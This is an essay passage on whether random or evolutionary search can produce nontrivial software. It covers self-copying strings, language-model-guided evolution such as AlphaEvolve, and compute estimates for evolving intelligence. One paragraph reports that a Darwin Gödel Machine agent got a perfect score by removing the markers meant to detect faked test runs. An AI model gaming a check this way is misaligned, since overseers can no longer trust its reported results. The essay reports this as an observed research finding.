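Selection can begin without anyone choosing a score to select by. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 random strings of 64 bytes. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could overwrite its own code, and separated the halves. Little happened at first, but in about 40% of runs, a string that could copy itself over its neighbours appeared within 16,000 rounds, and such strings soon took over.

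The emergence of self-copying strings is the best example of random code turning into something interesting by itself. The strings were selected only for copying, because those that copied themselves became more common. The choice of language still mattered, since the researchers saw no self-copying strings arise in a minimal language with only one instruction. Copying itself is also far simpler than what a scientist does. Even in the Tierra simulation, which started with a program that could already copy itself, it was hard to keep new kinds of behaviour appearing.

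### Edits proposed by language models

Lenat compared a large program to thousands of parts in an unstable equilibrium, where almost any random change causes an error. Programmers make changes that usually leave the rest of the program working, and a language model trained on their code can learn to do the same.

Joel Lehman and colleagues tried this in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They trained a language model on changes programmers had made to code, and tested it on programs with several bugs. As the number of bugs increased, random changes became far less likely to repair a program, but the model's changes were affected much less. The researchers then used the model to propose changes in an evolutionary search, which started from a few hand-written programs describing simulated walking robots and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. They chose distance travelled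 as the goal and decided which differences in the robots' bodies counted as variety.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines language models with selection in a similar way. It keeps a collection of programs with their scores, shows some of them to a model, asks for an improvement, and runs the new program through a test the user wrote. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for this case, from 1969, takes 49.

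Its developers also tested the system with parts removed. It performed worse when the model had to keep editing the original program instead of building on earlier improvements, and when they used only a small language model, so selection and good suggestions both contributed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system in which a coding agent edits its own code. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% as it rewrote its tools and procedures. The system did worse when the researchers made it build only on its latest version instead of keeping an archive of earlier versions it could return to.

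The researchers also tried to use the system to stop agents from faking test runs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the fakes. More than forty years earlier, a EURISKO rule had got credit for other rules' conjectures in much the same way.

A language model can make P in the formula t/P enormously larger for programs that resemble what people have written. Running the model takes far more compute than running a short random program, but that hardly matters if it avoids 10²⁰ failed attempts. It is harder to say how much this would help find a program with a scientist's curiosity, because there is no finished example to learn from. The search would also still need a test. In AlphaEvolve the user writes it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used benchmarks that people had made.

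### Whether anyone has evolved real software

Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who concluded in 2018 that there was a "complete absence of success in evolving nontrivial software from scratch and without human assistance". He attributed most of the progress to using more computing power to search more possibilities, much as one would expect from random search.

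AutoML-Zero is evidence against that last point, because random search found nothing on the harder tasks, even though they were still simple. AutoML-Zero also started from empty programs. But the network it rediscovered takes about a dozen lines of code, so whether the network counts as nontrivial depends on if we judge a program by its length or by what it does.

AlphaEvolve's discoveries are clearly nontrivial, but it doesn't start from scratch. Its language models were trained on an enormous amount of human code, and people write the tests. Yampolskiy's claim therefore still seems true if we insist on all his conditions together. Automated search can still produce valuable programs, but the successful systems don't try to meet those conditions.

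One of Yampolskiy's explanations that has held up well is that there may be no path of gradual improvements to most useful software, because a nearly correct program often doesn't work at all. Language models don't remove this problem, but they can make several matching changes at once, which lets them cross gaps between working programs that would stop a search making one random change at a time.

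### What evolution needed

The strongest reason to hope for more from blind search is that it seems to have worked once, when evolution produced scientists without a designer or a plan.

However, evolution starts each generation from parents that were good enough to survive and reproduce, rather than drawing organisms at random. It can therefore build on partial progress, as someone can with the lock that clicks. The environment, including predators, parasites and rivals that kept changing, tested the organisms, so nobody had to write a test. Engineers who wanted to repeat the process on a computer would have to supply such an environment as well.

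Evolution also had an enormous amount of time and material. Yampolskiy, as quoted by Mind Matters, estimated that if all the DNA on Earth were active at once, it would carry out about 10³⁹ operations a second, around 10²² times as many as a leading supercomputer of the 2010s. He also used estimates by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) for simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution. Doing this in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, or at least ten trillion supercomputers running at 10¹⁸ operations a second each. Engineers might need much less computation, since evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence and most of its activity went into other things, but they would have to design any shortcuts they used.

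Even that much computing might not be enough. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and that perhaps only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Our own existence doesn't rule this out, because anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. This is called an observer selection effect.

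Other animals provide better evidence, because we could have existed without them. Crows and octopuses can solve unfamiliar problems, although our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Evolution therefore seems to have produced fairly intelligent animals more than once since then. We can't infer much from this about how much luck it took to reach that ancestor, or to get from something like a crow's intelligence to a scientist's.
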